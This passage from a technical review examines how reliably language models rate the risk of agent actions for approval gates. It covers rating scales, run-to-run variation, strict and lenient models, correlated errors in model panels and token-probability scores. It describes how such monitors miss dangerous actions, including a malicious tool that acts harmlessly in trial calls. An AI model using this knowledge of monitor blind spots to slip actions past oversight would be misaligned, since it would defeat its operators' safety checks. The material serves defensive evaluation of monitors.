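Risk, like toxicity, runs from none to severe, whereas sentiment runs between two opposites. If that explains why toxicity ratings were more sensitive to the choice of scale, risk ratings may be too. But toxicity was the only task of its kind in the study, so the difference could have another cause. Either way, a risk scale should start at zero, as Jo and colleagues recommend for such quantities.

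Detailed instructions did not make the scores more stable. In half of the tests, the prompt included a rubric that described several aspects of the quantity, such as insults and threats for toxicity, and instructed the model to score each one before giving a final score. Sensitivity to scale differed by at most 0.007 between the rubric and plain prompts. More reasoning helped only slightly. When the sign changed, the share of texts that moved into a different third was 2.6 percentage points lower at the highest reasoning level than at the lowest. There was no clear improvement when the range changed.

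An operator who switches a rater from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale therefore needs a new threshold, tuned on actions that the rater has rated on the new scale. Dividing the old threshold by five is not enough.

### Which scale is best?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend a scale from 0 to 5, the range that did worst in Dai and Wang's test. In their study, twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on three scales. The items included sentence pairs to compare for similarity, possibly toxic statements, summaries and chatbot answers. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024.

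Li and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient to measure agreement between the average human score and the average model score. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and falls if models order the items differently from people or score them consistently higher or lower. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dai and Wang allowed only whole numbers, so their 0–5 scale had six values. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could make distinctions as fine on the short scale as on the long one, for example by giving a 3.7.

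The two studies also measured different things. Dai and Wang tested whether a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, which doesn't require its numbers to match anyone else's. Li and colleagues tested whether models gave the same numbers as people, who also changed scales, so a scale could do well on that test because it suits human raters.

The best scale depends on the task, even within one study. Li and colleagues found the closest agreement on a 0–100 scale for sentence similarity (0.928, against 0.905 for 0–5) and on a 0–10 scale for chatbot answers (0.570, against 0.517). Jo and colleagues found that ratings on three-point whole-number scales agreed least with human labels for sentiment but most for political leaning.

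None of these targets is the harm an action causes. A developer choosing a scale for a gate should test two or three on labelled actions and compare the misses and false alarms near the intended threshold. The 0–20 scale is a reasonable candidate, but the evidence does not justify adopting it without testing.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Some raters also avoid the highest and lowest scores. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score 597 drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The drawings came from a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. People had given each score to about 100 of the drawings.

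GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, about as often as the best image model that Zhang and colleagues trained for the task. But it tended to avoid the ends of the scale. When the human score was 0, GPT-5 gave a score of 1 for 57 of 97 drawings, and when the human score was 5, it gave a score of 4 for 60 of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed this tendency more strongly.

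Any rater that makes mistakes will make some towards the middle, because an error at the end of a scale can only go inwards. But such errors affected 34% of GPT-5's scores, compared with 26% of the trained model's. GPT-5 was also able to give a 5, but it gave one to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5.

Adding five scored example drawings for each level to the prompt raised the share of correct scores from 22% to 52% for drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% for those that deserved a 0. Removing the medical vocabulary from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, lowered the share to 5% for drawings that deserved a 5.

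Small errors matter a lot near a threshold. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had similar average errors (0.67 and 0.75 points), but GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19% of the drawings that people had scored above 3, and GPT-5.4 flagged 55%.

Models do not avoid the ends of every scale. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the maximum confidence for two-thirds of its answers. But a developer should check whether a model avoids the top level before setting a threshold there, which is where OpenHands sets it by default. If a model avoided answering `high`, it would rate dangerous actions `medium` and they would run.

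### Words for likelihood

Words avoid the false precision of a score like 73, but a gate can use them only if they have definite meanings. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether models use probability words consistently. They gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, centred on values from 5% to 95%, and asked them to choose one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The prompts presented the estimates as forecasts of floods, cancer, allergic reactions and other events.

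Most of the models were consistent, with six of the nine scoring above 0.8 on a measure of how often repeated runs gave the same term. Calibration was worse. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' calibration score measures whether a model gives stronger terms to higher probabilities, with a penalty for terms it never uses. A model that called a 30% risk "likely" and a 60% risk "unlikely" would lose points even if it did so every time. The score does not measure whether a model's terms match how often harm occurs.

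GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration and a perfect 1 for consistency. The next best models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B, scored 0.78 and 0.70 for calibration. GPT-5.4's choices differed from the ranges that experts assign to the terms by an average of 8 percentage points, while most other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the risk.

The title therefore describes small models better than large ones, since six of the nine models had 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to express the estimates' uncertainty in words (0.37), so its skill with likelihood did not extend to every verbal scale. The task was also easier than rating an action, because the prompt supplied the probabilities and the model only had to translate them.

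A model may translate perfectly between numbers and words, but a reader may still understand the words differently. Even official definitions of "likely" differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 60% to 90% for NATO.

People can interpret the same probability word very differently. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. One possible reason is that a 10% chance is high for an avalanche. Similarly, most of an agent's actions are harmless, so a rater or user might call a 10% chance of losing a colleague's work "likely".

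The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people often use probability words such as "likely" fairly consistently themselves but differ widely from each other, although some studies question whether individuals are consistent. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* says that giving readers a table of definitions helps only a little. An approval gate that shows a user the word "likely" should therefore show the intended probability range beside it.

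### A rubric that gives different risks the same score

Many rubrics use words for both likelihood and severity and then turn the combination into one number. The five-label scale in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, mentioned earlier, does this. A run with no risk gets a 3, and the other four labels form a small table:

| | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 2 | 1 |
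| Likely | 1 | 0 |

In effect, a run loses one point if harm is possible, another if it is likely, and another if it would be severe. The step from "possible" to "likely" therefore counts as much as the step from "mild" to "severe". In the rubric, mild harm is small and often reversible, such as deleting a file the user can recover from the trash. Severe harm includes irreversible damage and losses above $1,000.

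Suppose a gate used these scores, with "possible" meaning a 5% chance of harm and "likely" a 60% chance. Suppose also that a mild harm wastes half an hour of work, a severe harm 1,000 hours, and a false alarm one hour.

Running an action labelled "Likely Mild Risk" loses an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 hours, while stopping it loses an average of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 hours, so the gate should run it. Running one labelled "Possible Severe Risk" loses an average of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 hours, while stopping it loses an average of 0.95 hours, so the gate should stop it. Both actions have a score of 1, so no threshold on the score would make the gate run the first and stop the second.

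With these figures, stopping everything with a score of 1 or less is much the safer of the two mistakes, because it wastes a tenth of an hour on each mild case but saves about 49 hours on each severe one. The operator could avoid both mistakes by having the gate ignore the score and use the label, which the rubric has the model write first. The tie did not matter in the original study, which counted a run as safe only if it scored 3.

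The rubric is a small risk matrix, a table that combines ratings for frequency and severity to set a priority. Organisations use such tables in fields as different as road building and counter-terrorism. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) pointed out that little research had checked whether they improve decisions, and examined their mathematical weaknesses. Talbot (2018) defends the tables as a way to focus a discussion, but lists some of Cox's objections, including that the tables can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards and can give different hazards identical ratings.

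A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)* illustrates with an example from Cox about environmental hazards. The five-label rubric can do the same. A payment with a 60% chance of losing $1,100 has an expected loss of $660 and is labeled "Likely Severe Risk", which scores 0. A payment with a 5% chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $50,000 but is labeled only "Possible Severe Risk", which has the safer score of 1. A gate that stopped only actions scored 0 would stop the first payment and let the second through.

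Using the label instead of the score would break the tie but not fix this error, because "severe" covers both $1,100 and $1 million. People using a matrix in a meeting can notice and discuss a case that looks wrong, whereas a gate receives only the rating.

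## Do repeated runs and different models give the same rating?

Even after an operator has settled the rules, the scale and the order of every list, the branch deletion may get a 45 on one run and a 55 on the next, and another model may give it a 70 every time. Running the rater again helps with the variation between runs but not with the disagreement between models.

### Why identical prompts give different ratings

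A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a number or part of a word), and the software around it usually draws one at random. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a rater gives "6" a probability of 60% and "7" a probability of 40%, it answers 7 in 40% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in about 31% at 0.5. At zero, the software takes the most probable token, so the answer should always be 6.

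In practice, a model's ratings can still vary between runs at temperature zero. Computers round intermediate results, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding alone doesn't fully explain the variation, because the same additions in the same order always give the same result. The order changes because a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up the sums. An action's rating can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

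A difference in the last digit of a token's probability usually doesn't change which token ranks first. But it can when two tokens are nearly tied, and a model that reasons before giving a rating then continues its reasoning from a different word.

Engineers can force a fixed order of additions, but this slows the server. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025 and got identical outputs from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs, but the server handled about 61.5% less work. A later version reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down its whole batch. In one test, throughput fell by 56%.

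*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies a source of variation that remains even when a server handles one request at a time. Most of a gate's prompts begin with the same rules, so the server can store the results of processing them and reuse those results. The model then processes fewer tokens in one pass, which can again change the arithmetic. An operator who uses a rater through a commercial API usually controls none of this.

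### How much one rater varies

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) had models judge single steps by agents, which is close to what a gate does. The agent read a record up to a risky moment, such as a scheduled shutdown while a program held unsaved work, and wrote its next thought and action. Three models then rated 84 of these actions as safe or unsafe, three times each at temperature zero. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on five actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on two and Claude Opus 4.6 on one, so each model's three runs agreed on 94.0% to 98.8% of the actions. Agreement was as low as 86.6% when the models instead graded the agent's awareness of the risk on a four-level scale.

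These figures are similar to the jitter that Weng and colleagues measured on whole agent runs (0.7% to 6.8% between two runs). A gate's rater might vary more, because Shang and colleagues told their raters the danger in each scenario. But it might also vary less, because Shang and colleagues deliberately included cases that had split a panel of models, which are probably harder than average.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found much more variation between runs, but in older models and on a different task. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025, chose the better of two good answers to each of 29 questions. At temperature 1, each model judged each question 50 times. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, with ten runs per question, the shares fell to 2.8%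 and 7.9%.

The average combines very different results for easy and hard questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, but its verdicts conflicted more than 20% of the time on another eight. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers in the prompt, so some of the flips, including those at temperature zero, may come from the order and not from random variation in the model's output.

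When the same two models scored each answer from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points. Nearly all the answers were good and averaged above 9, so their scores had little room to vary upwards. Scores in the middle of the scale may vary more. Among the patch reviewers that Kudum and colleagues tested, the stated probability of failure changed by 5 to 15 percentage points on average when the same prompt was rerun.

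A developer who looks only at overall results can miss inconsistency in individual ratings. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model judged three times from the same records whether agents had succeeded, and the success rate varied by less than 2 percentage points. The rate could be that stable even if many verdicts changed between runs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Rankings can also look stable when individual scores vary. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how sycophantic some texts were, at three temperatures. The variance of each text's score grew about tenfold with temperature, so the standard deviation roughly tripled. Yet the correlation between average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. Averaging had removed most of the variation before the comparison,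 but a gate that uses a single rating is exposed to all of it.

A model can give consistent ratings that are wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models at temperature zero on choosing the better of two answers, and measured run-to-run reliability for 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B was the most reliable, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it had the strongest bias towards answers in one position, 19 percentage points away from an even split, and on the hardest set of questions its agreement with the correct answers was the third lowest of the 21.

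### Averaging and voting at a threshold

Suppose a rater's scores for the branch deletion average 6.5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the gate stops actions rated 7 or more. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is (7 − 6.5) / 0.8 = 0.625 standard deviations above the mean, and about 27% of runs reach it. The mean of *n* independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.8/√*n*, which is 0.36 for five runs. The threshold is then 1.4 standard deviations away, and the five-run mean reaches it about 8% of the time.

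The table also shows what happens with a harsher rater, whose scores for the same action average 7.5.

| Rule | Stopped by a rater averaging 6.5 | Stopped by a rater averaging 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 27% | 73% |
| Mean of five runs | 8% | 92% |
| Majority of five runs | 12% | 88% |
| Highest of five runs | 79% | over 99% |

If 6.5 is the right rating, every stop is an error. Averaging five runs then makes the first rater much more accurate but the second less accurate, because the second is harsher and adds the same extra point in every run. More runs would not remove that point, but raising the second rater's threshold to 8 would compensate for it.

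Voting does slightly worse than averaging here because it counts a 7.1 and a 9 as the same vote. Voting is the natural choice for raters that answer in words or verdicts. In Yagubyan's data, a single run's verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority vote of three runs raised that to about 90%, and a vote of eleven raised it to 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 votes did not reach 95%.

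Few actions need that many runs. If a rater's scores for a file read average 3, the threshold of 7 is five standard deviations away, so random variation makes no practical difference. A gate could repeat the rating only when the first score is within a point or two of the threshold, which would avoid most of the extra runs. Setting the temperature to zero takes even less compute, but it decides close calls arbitrarily. A rater that gives "6" a 51% probability and "7" a 49% probability will nearly always return 6, and the operator won't see that 7 was almost as likely.

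### Harsh and lenient models

The preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether some language models mark more strictly than others, as human examiners do. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times on the 0-to-1,000 scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On average, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a model by correlation would not notice this difference in strictness.

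Sunkavalli also divided the variance of the scores among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 56.7% |
| Model's overall harshness | 16.7% |
| Model's harshness on a particular topic | 1.0% |
| Model's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% |
| Jitter between runs | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the variation in the last row. Based on these figures, a single score from a randomly chosen model has a standard deviation of about 98 points around the average that all such models would give the essay. Averaging ten runs of that model reduces this only to about 89 points. Averaging one run from each of five models reduces it to about 44 with half as many calls, because the differences between models also partly cancel out.

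But the average of many models can also be wrong. Eleven of the twelve models gave lower scores than the humans did, and the average over all twelve was 88 points below the human scores. The 88-point gap is less certain than the spread between the models, because the human scores came from websites that mark practice essays and little is known about who gave them. On a set of English essays marked by two trained examiners, the examiners' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of eleven models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven raters would be expected to have a wider range than two, but the standard deviation among the models was also 8 to 15 times that of the examiners.

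A pass mark turns a model's harshness into wrong decisions, much as a gate's threshold does. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays, meaning that it failed them but the human scores passed them. When Sunkavalli estimated the model's average error from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it, wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction removed the model's overall harshness but not its errors on individual essays.

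An operator can't look up in advance which models are harsh. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide, the order of the models from lenient to harsh barely changed for Portuguese but changed considerably for English. A model's relative harshness can also reverse between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest model on the English essays. But in *OpenSkillRisk*, where three models judged the same agent runs, it was systematically more lenient about dangerous behaviour than the benchmark's main rater. Provider updates can also change a model's harshness.

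### Different models, same agent actions

Shang and colleagues again provide the best comparison on single actions. For the 84 safety verdicts, they added GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the three models from the repeated runs. All five models agreed on only 38 actions. None of the three retested models changed its own verdict on more than five, so for these actions the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of run.

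The full set of 243 cases also covered the agents' awareness of risk and type of response. All three human annotators agreed on 165 of them, and all three main model raters agreed on 122. The sample favoured cases on which the models disagreed, so the comparison understates how often they would agree on ordinary actions.

*Lumen-bench* (2026) reports much higher agreement. Three models judged 607 responses by tool-using models as harmful or harmless, and their verdicts matched 95.2% to 97.5% of the time. But these are raw figures, which can be high just because most verdicts are "harmless".

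Some models disagree because they look at different evidence. In *OpenSkillRisk*, the raters could open the files from each agent's run, but Gemini 3 Flash opened nothing in 64.5% of its completed judgements and relied on the instructions and a description of the task. Its agreement with the main rater rose substantially when it did use its tools. An operator who sees two raters disagree should check whether they looked at the same evidence before concluding that one is harsher.

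How often a model disagrees with human annotators also varies by language. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models judged records of agents working in several languages. Across the languages, one model disagreed with the annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%.

How much raters agree also depends on what they are judging. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six models' judgements of text and found moderate to high agreement on safety for answers about violence. For automated decisions and regulated advice, the models agreed less on safety than on any other criterion. An agent's actions often raise questions more like these, such as whether a vague request authorised a deletion.

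Models can also give similar ratings that all differ from people's. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), human experts mostly gave cybersecurity scenarios risk scores of 3 to 5, while five models mostly gave 1 to 3. The models' scores rose and fell with the experts' scores, but every model underestimated the risk by the experts' standard, so averaging the five models' scores would not remove the error.

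### Why panels add less than their size suggests

A panel asks several models and combines their ratings by averaging or voting. It works best if the models make different mistakes. Suppose *n* raters have equally variable errors and each pair of raters has an error correlation of ρ. The average of their ratings is then only as precise as the average of

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With ρ = 0, nine raters count as nine. With ρ = 1, they count as one. As the panel grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/ρ, and adding more raters of the same kind cannot raise it further.

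*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. A larger panel with the same average correlation could be equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or combining them with other established methods, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

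Better models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels whose raters chose the better answer in each of 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of human preferences about safety.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective raters | Average member's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68% |
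| Six leading models, including these three | 0.41 | 2.0 | 68% | 67% |
| Five small open-weight models | 0.29 | 2.3 | 65% | 69% |
| The six leading and five small models together | 0.25 | 3.1 | 67% | 71% |

Although the three strongest models come from different companies, together they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent raters. In a second test, on RewardBench, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors with each other as Google's models did. Using models from several companies is therefore weak protection against shared mistakes.

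Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent, though a weak model can have independent errors just because it makes many of them. Mixing also gave the highest majority accuracy on the safety pairs, but the eleven-model panel did no better than the average member of the strong trio. With 300 pairs, differences of two or three percentage points could be chance. On RewardBench, the trio alone beat the mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%.

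Nobody has published the same calculation for proposed agent actions, but the accuracy figures from Shang and colleagues are consistent with its result. On action safety, the majority of five models matched the human label for 66 of 84 actions, and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched it for 65, so an operator would pay for five ratings per action to get one more of the 84 right. A panel is still useful for a new kind of action, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has labelled examples, and a panel avoids relying entirely on the worst one.

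### Stopping an action if any rating is high

A gate that fears misses can act on the highest rating instead of the average, as OpenHands does when it combines its risk analysers. Suppose two raters each miss 20% of dangerous actions and each raise false alarms on 2% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both miss the same dangerous action only 4% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.6, like that of the strong trio on the safety pairs, both miss it with probability

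0.2² + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.136.

The second rater then cuts the miss rate from 20% to 13.6% and raises the false-alarm rate to 2.8%. If the raters' errors were independent, both rates would be about 4%. So when raters share errors, taking the highest rating prevents fewer misses but also adds fewer false alarms.

Taking the highest of several runs of the same rater is harder to justify. With the standard deviation of 0.8 from the earlier example, the highest of five runs averages about 0.9 points above the rater's mean, and each extra run widens that gap. An operator could get most of the same effect without extra calls by lowering the threshold.

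*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) combines both rules in a filter for users' requests, not agents' actions. A model rewrites each request in five more direct versions, and four models rate the original and each rewrite from 0 to 10. The filter averages the four ratings for each of these six texts and blocks the request if any average reaches 6. Averaging limits the influence of one harsh model, while using the highest average is meant to catch harmful intent hidden behind a cover story. Each request needs 24 ratings as well as the rewriting, which would take a lot of computation for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

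Disagreement within a panel of models can be more useful than the panel's verdict, because it can show which verdicts are less reliable. In Shang and colleagues' sample, which favoured disputed cases, five models matched the human label in 37 of 38 cases when they all agreed on whether an action was safe. When they split, the majority was right in only 29 of 46. A gate could follow unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person. But models can share errors, and Kohli's nine models were wrong on about 9% of the items on which they all agreed. The rule could also take a lot of human time, since it would have sent more than half of the actions in Shang and colleagues' sample to a person.

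## Are token probabilities better risk scores than stated numbers?

A model that rates an action's risk at 45 might have given a different number. Rerunning the prompt many times shows how probable each answer was, but this is slow. Software that can read the model's token probabilities directly needs only one run. A token-probability score is computed from those probabilities, whereas a verbalized score is the number the model writes out.

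### Comparing two labels

The simplest token-probability score compares two labels. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, use one to rate tool calls. If *x* describes the agent's work so far and the call it proposes, the score is

*r*(*x*) = P(high_risk | *x*) / (P(high_risk | *x*) + P(low_risk | *x*)),

and the gate rejects the call if *r*(*x*) reaches a threshold. Suppose the rater gives `high_risk` a probability of 30% and `low_risk` 50%. Its most probable written answer is `low_risk`, but *r* is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so a gate with a threshold of 0.2 would stop the call.

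Yan and colleagues built a test in which a malicious tool behaves normally during three trial calls and does harm only if the agent's final call has certain settings. They trained several small models on labelled cases to produce a risk score. The best of them, based on Mistral-7B, missed 4.2% of the harmful calls and raised false alarms on 5.0% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4, which judged the calls without such training, missed 22.2% and raised false alarms on 80.4%. The training, rather than the token probabilities, probably explains most of that gap, because a simple classifier that only weighs words, trained on the same input as the small models, missed 9.1% and raised false alarms on 17.7%.

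Yan and colleagues tuned the threshold on labelled training cases, so *r* does not have to be a calibrated probability.

A label can often be spelled in several ways, such as "YES" and "Yes", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each label before comparing the labels. It also points out that a bare yes or no discards most of the ranking information in those probabilities. If Anthropic's engineers read the probabilities behind the yes-or-no first stage of Claude Code's auto mode, they could set a threshold and adjust it without rewriting the instructions.

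Because the formula divides by the combined probability of the two labels, it can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to write either one. If `high_risk` has a probability of 3% and `low_risk` 1%, *r* is 0.75, even though the model had a 96% chance of writing something else. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), a recommender system that uses token probabilities for ratings from 1 to 5, checks that the five rating tokens have a combined probability above 0.9.

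### Averaging over digits

With a numeric scale, the software can compute the expected score by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a rater gives the branch deletion a 3 with probability 0.5, a 7 with probability 0.3 and an 8 with probability 0.2. At temperature zero it writes 3. The expected score is

0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.2.

With a threshold of 5, the gate would allow the deletion if it used the written score and stop it if it used the expected score. With a threshold of 7, it would allow the deletion using either score, even though half of the probability is on scores of 7 or higher. An operator who is worried about missing risky actions could set a limit on that probability instead, for example by stopping any action with more than a 20% probability of a score of 7 or higher.

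*TrustJudge* (2025) argues for the expected score because taking only the most probable score treats very different distributions as the same. The expected score can do this too, since it is 5.2 both for an action with 90% of its probability on 5 and 10% on 7 and for one with 80% on 5 and 20% on 6.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested the method on text quality, with four models from 2024. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the probability-weighted average of the possible judgements matched people's preferences more often than the most probable judgement did. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, its most probable scores tied for 17% of the pairs, and the weighted averages picked the preferred answer in 72% of those. The token probabilities therefore recover some of the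 distinctions that are lost when a model writes the same few numbers repeatedly.

### The 2024 study of risk scores

Cruz and colleagues ran the largest early comparison of the two kinds of score, using 17 models to estimate facts about census respondents. In the main task, a model read ten facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and estimated whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. For the token-probability score, the model chose between answers A and B, and the software averaged the result over both answer orders. For the verbalized score, the model stated a probability between 0 and 1.

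Some of the models were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Others were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow requests, as they do for chat assistants. These are the results for some of the larger models and GPT-4o mini:

| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (instruction-tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
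| Mixtral 8x22B (instruction-tuned) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (base) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B (instruction-tuned) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Token probabilities ranked people slightly better than stated numbers did, but the stated numbers were better calibrated for most instruction-tuned models. The base models' token scores clustered around 0.5, which made them underconfident, while the instruction-tuned models' scores were often near 0 or 1. Instruction tuning did not change the AUROC of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, but it made their token scores overconfident.

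These models are now old, and none of them rated an action. But the task, unlike most tests of confidence, resembles risk rating in that cases with the same description can have different outcomes. Two people with the same ten characteristics can have different incomes, and two deletions that look the same to a rater can have different consequences. A calibrated rater must often give such cases scores in the middle of the scale, but the instruction-tuned models' token probabilities rarely fell there.

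### Comparisons since 2025

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared the two kinds of score most directly on safety. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model trained to reason before answering, labelled texts from nine test sets as safe or unsafe and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues also recorded the model's probabilities for the two labels, and repeated both measurements with reasoning switched off. The table shows the share of unsafe texts that each score caught with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts.

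| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the stated confidence caught no unsafe texts on five of the nine sets. Clustering would explain this, because if more than 1% of the safe texts share the highest score, any threshold that flags a text exceeds the 1% limit on false alarms. The two scores otherwise ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, so token probabilities were better mainly when few false alarms were allowed. Even then, the best of the four scores missed 69% of the unsafe texts.

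Recent evidence is mixed on whether token probabilities are better calibrated than stated numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model estimated which of two answers was better for 490 pairs. Its stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average across the bins, and its token probabilities were off by 0.27. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the opposite for models' confidence in their own answers, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. But those token probabilities had already been adjusted with a correction fitted on labelled cases. A similar correction reduced the ECE of stated confidence to between 0.005 and 0.032, so the comparison provides little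 evidence about the raw scores.

The comparison can also depend on what text precedes the answer when researchers measure its token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changed only that text and kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed. They tested five small models on four datasets, for 20 combinations. When the answer followed only the bare question, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 for ranking right answers above wrong ones, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The token probabilities' average rose to 0.757 when the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it. This change clearly reversed which score ranked better in 8 of the 20 combinations.

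Kim and Kang measured the probability of the answer's own words, not of a label such as "unsafe", so the size of the effect may differ for risk ratings. Still, a developer should measure the probabilities with the exact prompt that the gate will use.

### Guard models

Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and software can easily read a score from the probability of the label. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine early guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found them overconfident. The lowest average ECE of any guard model was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' responses. WildGuard, the best calibrated on prompts, was very good at classifying prompts designed to get around safety training, but its ECE on them was 34.9%.

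The problem has not disappeared. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, the model family whose scores were so badly off when Messoudi and Mansar used it to detect injections. Their own guard reverses the question. Instead of asking how probable the label "unsafe" is given the text, it estimates how probable the text is given each label:

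*s* = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

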